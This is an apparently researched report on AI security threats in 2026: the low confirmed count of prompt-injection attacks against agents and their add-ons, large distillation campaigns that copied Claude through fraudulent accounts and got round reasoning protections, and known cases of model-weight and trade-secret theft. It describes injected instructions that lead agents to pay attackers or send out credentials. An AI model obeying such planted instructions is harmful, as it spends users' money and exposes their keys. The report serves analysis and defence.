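Lists of incidents can blur these differences and add mistakes. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that "over 50 companies" were involved, but Microsoft had found 31 companies and 50 requests. The entry also says that the practice indirectly harms users, which Microsoft's count of links can't establish. Adding up such entries would give a marketing trick, a patched flaw and a theft of credentials equal weight.

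### Do easier crimes pay better?

One explanation for the small number of confirmed serious attacks is that criminals have better options. Google gives roughly this explanation for the past, saying that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, that injections seemed exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

A rough calculation for the fake Python library supports this. Suppose 10,000 agents read the page and one in five can spend money, as in the survey of consumers. If four in 26 of those obey the instructions, as in Zscaler's test, about 308 agents pay $3 each and the attackers make $923. If the agents obey as rarely as the closed models in the web study, the attackers get about 12 payments, or $36. The number of visits is invented, and programmers may grant different permissions from consumers, but the attackers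 would need a very large audience to make much money.

The attackers could ask for more than $3, but a large payment is more likely to make the agent stop and ask its user. By comparison, the extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 report demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. TeamPCP's choice of ordinary malware and the attempt to sell the fake licence key to people as well as agents also suggest that attackers expect to earn little from prompt injection alone.

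This explanation works less well for credentials. A single cloud key can give access to a whole company's systems, so an injection that steals one could be very valuable even if it rarely works. If attackers' better options were the whole explanation, we would still expect to see injections where agents hold valuable keys.

### Or does nobody notice?

The other explanation is that serious attacks happen and the scans miss them. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and nobody can search all private email for planted text. An attacker can also show an injection only to AI agents and give crawlers a harmless page.

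Searching for known phrases also biases the results, because careful thieves, unlike pranksters, have a reason to avoid them. The 13 attempts at data theft are therefore a minimum, and the scan probably missed a larger share of the serious injections than of the jokes.

Victims may not notice either, because a payment by an agent with permission to pay looks like any other purchase, and they can't tell from a stolen key how the thief got it. In the sandbox case, Anthropic could describe the theft because the criminal was using Claude. Otherwise the vendor might have learned only that somebody had its credentials.

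Even with poor detection, though, large thefts of money would be hard to miss. People who lose thousands of dollars usually complain, even if they don't know the cause. If injections were regularly emptying accounts, banks and cryptocurrency services would probably have noticed a pattern of agents making payments that their users didn't want. Data theft can go unnoticed for much longer.

### What changed in late 2026

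If the count is low partly because detection is poor, searching in new places should turn up more attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on one such search. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including skills (add-ons that teach an agent a task) and MCP servers (which connect agents to outside tools and data).

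Among the components that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% of skills and 22% of MCP servers contained prompt injections or tool poisoning, a related trick in which the harmful instructions come with a tool the agent uses. Of the flagged skills, 44% had instructions to send data out. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show what share of all add-ons is dangerous. They also don't show how many people installed the components, some of which could be researchers' tests. Even so, attempts to get data out of agents were much more prominent here than on public web pages, where they made up fewer than one in a thousand injections.

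Ox's search and the file that Forever Security found make poor detection a more convincing explanation than it was in the spring, at least for attempted attacks. They also fit the idea that criminals choose the easiest profitable route. Once someone installs an add-on, it is part of the agent's work, so the attacker doesn't have to hope that the right agent will visit a web page. The agent may also have access to valuable credentials.

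For ordinary web pages, low returns still seem the better explanation for the small number of known victims. Several teams have searched these pages, and most of the injections they found were crude and rarely worked in tests. For coding agents and their add-ons, the small number of known victims is much weaker evidence of safety, because researchers have only begun to look there and a stolen key can seldom be traced to the instruction that exposed it.

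## Campaigns to copy models through their answers

A rival laboratory may want a model's abilities, and it can copy some of them through distillation. During 2026, American companies and government agencies accused Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling American models on an enormous scale. The accusers published many figures on the number of requests, but much less information on how far the copying helped the laboratories.

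### From recorded answers to a new model

A distiller starts with a large set of questions, such as programming tasks or mathematical problems, and sends them to a strong model, the teacher. The distiller records the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a weaker model, the student, on the rest. During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of p, its error is −log p, which is about 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. The training program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

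A developer that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't output, because these contain extra information. An outside customer usually gets only the text.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, divides a model's training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from much of the public internet, and in post-training, its developer refines it on chosen examples and problems. A teacher model can help in both phases by writing new practice material, supplying worked solutions, removing errors from existing data, or marking the student model's own attempts so that training rewards the good ones. Nearly any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a student has correctly translated a whole program into another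 programming language.

The student picks up habits as well as skills. Some Chinese models have claimed to be Claude, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, attributes this to training on recorded text, because models also learn the phrases that recur in it. The student doesn't pick up the teacher's safeguards, perhaps because a distiller has no reason to keep the refusals. It also doesn't get the general knowledge that the teacher gained in pre-training, so the distiller still has to pre-train a model or start from an open-weight one, and then pay for the computing power to train it on the answers.

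### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Leading models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, and a student model that learns to repeat it will be little better at the next problem. The reasoning contains the steps that lead to the answer, and Lambert thinks answers collected without it would be very hard to train on.

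Reasoning is also useful across subjects. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation helped a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the recorded exchanges contained little about either. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was. If the effect is large, a developer can't keep its model's most dangerous skills from being copied just by filtering questions about them.

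Developers therefore hide the full reasoning from customers or show only a summary. Several campaigns got round these protections, at least for a time, and Anthropic has since strengthened them.

### The first disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, programming or using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, to satisfy censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the rewrites to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

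Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers to train a model it had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that somebody was managing the traffic closely and wanted to copy the most capable model available.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses and details attached to the requests. Some of these led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, but according to Just Security, OpenAI also told a House of Representatives committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were collecting its models' answers.

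Eleven days before Anthropic's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It didn't name a country for this campaign, and it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers worldwide. Chinese laboratories are therefore probably not the only ones distilling models, although nearly everything published since has been about them.

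CNAS notes that the three laboratories in Anthropic's disclosure worked in similar ways and suggests they may have coordinated. A simpler explanation is that they used the same resellers, since campaigns can look alike when the same intermediary runs the accounts. Anthropic later found one pool of accounts that carried requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### The American government's accusations

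Michael Kratsios, the president's chief adviser on technology, addressed the subject in a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4 on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that it accused mostly Chinese groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models. Kratsios put the number of accounts in the tens of thousands, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum's plans were to share information with companies, help them defend themselves together, and look for ways to hold the foreign distillers to account. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, doubted that any of this would worry the laboratories.

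A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but praised ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models many American businesses rely on.

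The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory dated 8 September from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

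The advisory lists the models that each company copied from, and some of the details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Among them are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's later updates to both models could explain this, but the advisory doesn't mention them. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have used it without a false account. These oddities suggest that the lists mix different periods and kinds of use, but they don't undermine the main accusation.

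The agencies also argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development. A large number of requests shows that a company thought distillation was worth the effort, but not how much it improved the resulting model.

The agencies recommend, among other measures, that providers secretly give suspected distillers altered or less useful answers. Providers can also secretly switch these customers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This would lower V, the value of a successful campaign, without alerting the distiller, who might otherwise open new accounts. But customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers, and wouldn't know to complain.

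### Anthropic's figures from September

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published campaign totals for five laboratories. The daily averages in this table assume that the periods given as May to July lasted the full 92 days.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
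| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods too different in length to be used to rank the laboratories. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day. Daily averages can also mislead, because a short period may happen to be a busy one. Alibaba's campaign reached almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so the average for its busiest fortnight would have been much higher than the average for its full three months.

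The companies also used the exchanges for different purposes. Zhipu made more than 3 million in ten days of June, most of them to clean up reasoning it had already recorded. Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-training software and to produce training examples for three versions of Qwen. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work, so the same exchange could serve a customer and provide training material. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

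Those customers are the people most clearly harmed. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Both sets of data went to an American company, almost certainly without the customers' knowledge. Even if Beijing knew about distillation in general, as the agencies believe, it seems unlikely to have known about these transfers.

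Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. It didn't return Claude's answers to the customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model, and then extended it, to collect developers' requests. The evidence is that most of the copying began just as the trial was ending, but that timing is also consistent with Xiaomi offering the trial to attract customers and finding a use for the records afterwards.

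### Six companies or seven

The agencies and Anthropic both name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records.

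The lists probably differ because they draw on different information. Anthropic sees only requests to Claude, and it may not see all of those because customers can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' requests with the model's developer. Routing services, which send each request to whichever model suits it, make a campaign even harder to detect because they spread it across several providers. The totals in the table are therefore minimums for Claude, and there are no comparable public figures for GPT, Gemini or Grok.

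The lists also leave out small-scale distillers. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a Reuters report that a Chinese military cyberwarfare unit had distilled OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 into a small model that processes sensitive source code. Researchers at a university with links to the arms industry reportedly used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media. Neither group needed a rival to the best American models. The military unit wanted a small model that it could run on its own network to keep its secrets there, and an old, cheap model was good enough to distil from.

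### What a campaign would cost

Anthropic doesn't report what Alibaba paid, but the amount can be roughly estimated. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the campaigns disclosed in February. The list price of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models Alibaba used, was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Brevix's *AI / LLM Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The total cost therefore depends heavily on the share of tokens that are input. A programming agent sends long files and its earlier steps with every request, so four fifths of the tokens could be input, whereas a distiller who asks short questions and collects long chains of reasoning pays mostly for output.

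| Tokens per exchange | Tokens in 151 million exchanges | Cost if four fifths are input | Cost if all are output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $14 million | $38 million |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | $34 million | $94 million |

By comparison, CNAS says a leading model's training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If such a run cost $300 million, Alibaba's campaign would have cost between 5% and 31% as much at list prices. The campaign replaced part of the work of producing good training examples, for which a laboratory would otherwise have to pay experts or use its own scarce chips. Alibaba still had to train its models on the answers.

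Alibaba probably paid less than this. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which costs less than paying for each token. Some of their resellers use stolen keys or cards, so somebody else pays. Bans don't seem to have added much to the cost. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another pool. If a new account costs $10 (a made-up figure), replacing the closed ones would cost about $50,000.

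Smaller companies can afford smaller campaigns. On the same assumptions, Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges would have cost between $300,000 and $2.1 million. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so paying full price would have taken at most 2% of that year's revenue.

The calculation is also relevant to a dispute over the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out what DeepSeek's distilled data cost. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February would have cost less than $100,000 at list prices, and DeepSeek would have needed about sixty such campaigns to double the $5.6 million. The agencies allege a longer effort against several American companies, so the data may well have cost more. They may also have meant what DeepSeek would have spent to produce the data itself, which nobody has estimated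 publicly.

### Zhipu's change of target

Zhipu wanted its GLM-5.3 model to be good at hacking. Before the release, its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into practice problems and looked for a strong model to solve them. They first tried Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, which has stronger safeguards against hacking than the Opus models. Anthropic says that these safeguards spoiled the results and that Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other company's model solved the problems, and Opus 4.6 mostly graded its solutions.

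This is some of the clearest evidence so far that safeguards push misusers to other models, as the cost model predicted. The better safeguards lowered p for Fable, and Zhipu chose teacher models that were more likely to answer. Anthropic could see the switch because Zhipu moved part of the work to another Anthropic model.

It is less clear how much the safeguards achieved. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was still good at hacking. Training it on Fable's answers might have made it even better, or might have made little difference. As long as one capable model has weaker safeguards, stronger safeguards on other models mainly affect which company's answers a distiller uses. This gives companies a reason to agree on common standards, and it gives Anthropic a reason to publicise a case in which a competitor's safeguards performed worse than Fable's.

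Fable's safeguards against hacking may have done little to stop distillers who wanted other skills. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable data to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's report two days later mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other evidence, or Anthropic may have left a case out. Fable had been available for less than four weeks in total when Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of copying it, because Anthropic had taken it offline for much of June. An organised distiller can collect millions of answers in that time, so the accusation could be true, but there is less published evidence for it than for the campaigns against Opus.

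### How much Chinese progress it explains

CNAS argues that Chinese laboratories must benefit from distillation, because well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in something useless. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. China also has fewer companies that sell expert-written training data, so its laboratories may have needed a substitute. Limited tests by Epoch AI found that distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks.

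These are good reasons to think distillation helps, but they don't show how much. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could cause this, if practical skills are easier to copy, but it could also happen because developers chose to work on the skills customers pay for.

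CNAS overstates one comparison. Using Lambert's method, it puts the 16 million exchanges from February at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. A third would be 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. The laboratories also didn't take equal shares. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have contained about 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the estimate for R1.

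Lambert expects the value of any one teacher model to fade. In February he thought Claude Opus 4.6 was worth copying because it was unusually good at agentic work, but that other models would catch up within months and give distillers more teachers to choose from. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would only temporarily set back the laboratories that have come to depend on it, and that independent laboratories would suffer most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Yet the largest campaign Anthropic measured was Alibaba's. Large companies may use distillation because it is cheap, even if they could manage without it.

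Laboratories have other ways to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses how those with less computing power can replicate the leaders' innovations. A laboratory that reads about a training method and rebuilds it has copied an idea without distilling a model.

Distillation has probably made post-training faster and cheaper for several Chinese laboratories, especially for programming and agents. The agencies' stronger claim, that it is the core of how these companies build models, goes beyond the published evidence. Better defences might test that claim, because Chinese models should fall further behind if they depend on distillation. But American limits on renting advanced chips could also widen the gap.

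### Whether this is theft

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In their denials, neither the embassy nor the laboratories answered the detailed evidence that Anthropic says it has, such as requests it traced to named researchers. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so the laboratories can't easily rebut them one by one.

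Lambert accepts that some laboratories abuse their access and objects mainly to the phrase "distillation attack". bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) summarises his argument that the phrase confuses a training method every laboratory uses with jailbreaking, false identities and broken terms of service. Lambert worries that Congress and the White House could end up punishing American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. It is useful to distinguish the training method from the abuses because they have different legal consequences.

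Using a stolen card or API key is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers. CNAS thinks fraudulent access to American models may also count as wire fraud or computer fraud. A laboratory that pays for an account in its own name and trains on the answers may only have broken a contract. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls even this intellectual property theft, but the law is unsettled. American courts recognize copyright only in works with a human author, so a developer may not own its model's answers. A model's hidden reasoning might be better protected, as a trade secret, because the developer tries to keep it from customers. In April 2026, a day before the White House memorandum, a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers.

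Lawyers are also unsure how far companies can cooperate against distillers. CNAS says companies are slow to share what they know because of competition law and a statute on the privacy of stored communications. It asks the government to clarify that they may exchange details such as account patterns if they leave out customers' messages.

The accusers stand to gain from a broad definition of theft. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the restrictions have failed, but Anthropic argues that distillation explains a significant part of that progress, which would mean the restrictions are more effective than they seem. The argument could be correct, but Anthropic would benefit if policymakers believed it. Developers also trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's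 writing, much of it without permission. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusations in a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

CNAS's definition of "adversarial distillation" covers only unauthorised copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary. A California company that opened a thousand false accounts to copy Claude would not meet this definition, though Anthropic would lose just as much. American providers' terms forbid American rivals as well as foreign ones from training on their models' answers.

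Those rivals have a legal way to learn from Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling. If Moonshot trained Kimi partly on answers from American models, as the agencies allege, Thinking Machines may have legally acquired abilities that it couldn't legally have copied from Claude or GPT.

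## Known cases and assessments of model-weight theft

A rival that stole a model's weights would have little need to distil it. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time, whose developer keeps the weights private). Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that American companies have reported many cases of distillation, but few thefts of weights are known. The nearest cases are two leaks of models that their developers had already shared with outsiders, the theft of technical documents from Google, and an alleged bugging at OpenAI.

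### Two leaks of models that outsiders already had

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The person's identity and motive are still unknown. The files most likely came from an approved researcher, or from somebody a researcher had shared them with, because many people outside Meta already had legitimate copies.

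Meta learned of the leak because it was public. It asked websites to remove copies but couldn't get the files back, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. In June, two American senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta made the leaked weights obsolete by releasing a better model, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use.

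They were also cheap to train by today's standards. Meta reported that the largest LLaMA model took about a million hours of computing on a single advanced chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $2 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model that the employee had permission to use but not to publish. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, attributed the leak to over-enthusiasm, which suggests that the employee wanted to share the model rather than sell it. But Mistral had an interest in protecting its customer, and the employee has never publicly explained the leak. People discovered the leak when they tried the model, whose origin was then unknown, and noticed how much its answers resembled those of Mistral's own models.

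Mensch left a comment on the file's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral. He didn't demand that Hugging Face take the file down. He also explained that Mistral had built the model by training Llama 2 further and had made good progress since. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, within about a month of the leak.

In both cases the developer had handed out copies, so keeping the weights secret depended on every recipient being careful. The leaks are weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal weights from a developer that keeps every copy on computers it controls.

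### The engineer who took Google's designs

Linwei Ding's case is a better guide to what an insider can do, although he took no weights. According to The Wire China, which followed his trial, Ding moved from China to California at 23, worked for two chip-design companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The next year he began talking to a recruiter in China, who eventually put him in touch with six companies. Little came of these introductions, and one company thought he had too little experience developing GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on.

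In May 2022, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and in the same month he started copying confidential files. Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024). He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software that would make thousands of AI chips work together as one supercomputer. He told investors that his team had experience with Google's platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

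He seems to have wanted a career as a founder. MiraclePlus, the investment programme that accepted Zhisuan, normally paid $300,000 for 7% of a company, which would have valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. That valuation was for a startup with an experienced founder, so it is only a loose upper limit on what the stolen documents were worth to him.

Ding worked on the software that lets GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres, so Google allowed him to read about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. The company restricted its most sensitive documents to people who needed them, logged file transfers and looked for suspicious logins. Access restrictions could not stop an employee who was authorised to read the documents, so Google had to detect what he did with them afterwards.

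The documents covered the design of Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), its GPU systems, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Some described the sixth generation of TPUs, which Google announced in 2024, at least a year after Ding copied them. Such designs can stay useful longer than a model's weights because a company can apply them to every model it trains.

Accounts of the case differ widely on how much Ding took. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and a second one in 2025 mentioned more than 1,000. Reports of the verdict mention 2,000 pages. The Wire China's figures help reconcile these numbers. Ding copied more than 14,000 pages in total, and prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

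Google nearly missed the copying. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had copied 66 more files, and an investigator called him. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, Google received a tip that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Its staff reviewed his earlier activity only after this tip, and found copying that had begun 19 months before. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

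### A year in prison

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts but left the trade-secret counts in place. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

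Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued the files were personal notes that he never used, transferred or tried to sell. The Wire China confirms that prosecutors presented no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. They did show that he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He may have wanted them for later reference, or to have technical detail ready if investors asked for it, as one firm already had.

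On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in payments. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

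In the cost model, F is the penalty. Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison, so a would-be thief who looked only at the maximum would greatly overestimate F, though Ding also lost his job, his company and several years to the case. The chance of being caught, q, depended heavily on luck, because Ding might have been in Beijing if the tip had arrived ten days later.

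### The recording device at OpenAI

A more recent insider case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. The company used its own AI models to identify the device and trace it to an employee, then went to the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, in October. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

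The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that Alfozan was charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. In a later court filing, on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of which may contain trade secrets. They said they had also found a photograph of what looks like a confidential agreement between OpenAI and another company. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that the recordings date from throughout September, but OpenAI had said the employee planted the device only a few days before it was found. If both statements are right, that device can't account for all the recordings.

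Alfozan's motive is disputed. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. In November, Chhabria, also the judge in this case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

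If the allegations are true, someone who worked at a leading laboratory chose to record conversations, even though its models seem more valuable. He may not have had access to the weights. Meetings can also reveal plans, business deals and training methods, which a competitor could use without running a stolen model.

### What a thief gains, and what else is needed

Weights attract thieves because one copy gives permanent use of the model, without the developer's bans, filters or logs. The holder can also train the model to stop refusing requests, or adapt it to a new purpose. A spy agency might value the privacy most, since its questions to a hosted model could reveal its targets. It could also search its copy for weaknesses without alerting the developer, then exploit them in the public version.

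An open-weight model offers some of the same advantages as a stolen one, so the added benefit of stealing a model is its lead over the best free one. LLaMA and the leaked Mistral model both lost most of their appeal within months because better models came out.

The thief also needs chips, as the cost model's example showed, and engineers who can make the model run on them. A developer may have built its model for particular hardware and its own software, which isn't included in the weights. Ding's documents were about this kind of hardware and software. The thief also has to keep the theft secret, which is hard to do while making money from it. Users identified the leaked Mistral model from the way it answered, and a company that sold access to a stolen model would risk being caught the same way.

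Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model cost $500 million to train and that a foreign company steals it for $30 million. The stolen model brings in $20 million a month more than the best open-weight model would, but only until open-weight models catch up. Because it is larger, it costs $8 million a month more to run, leaving a gain of $12 million a month. The company's engineers need two months to get it working. If the company had half the chips, it would serve half as many customers and gain $6 million a month.

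| Time until open-weight models catch up | Months of profitable use | Net gain with enough chips | Net gain with half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | −$6 million | −$18 million |
| 6 months | 4 | $18 million | −$6 million |
| 9 months | 7 | $54 million | $12 million |

The theft loses money if open-weight models are four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, but becomes worthwhile if they are nine months behind, the upper end of the estimate that Tom's Hardware reported in November. If the need for secrecy limited the company to customers it trusted, and its extra income fell from $20 million to $12 million, it would lose $2 million even with a nine-month lead.

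These calculations exclude the $500 million the developer spent, because a thief saves that money only if they would otherwise have trained an equally good model. A rival laboratory that was about to do so might save most of it, along with many months of work, and could use the stolen model as a starting point for its next one. A much more expensive theft could be worthwhile for such a laboratory, or for a government that wants such a model.

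Outsiders can also copy a small part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The standard assessment of how well developers protect their weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists 38 ways someone might steal weights, based on published research, past attacks and interviews with about thirty experts, including people who had worked in national security or on security at AI companies.

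They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- getting access to data or networks
- physical access to the computers
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribing or pressuring staff

Few of these categories are specific to AI, and attackers had already used many of the methods against other targets, so a developer can't dismiss a method as too exotic. It also can't protect its weights with a single measure, because strong access controls won't stop a bribed employee who already has access.

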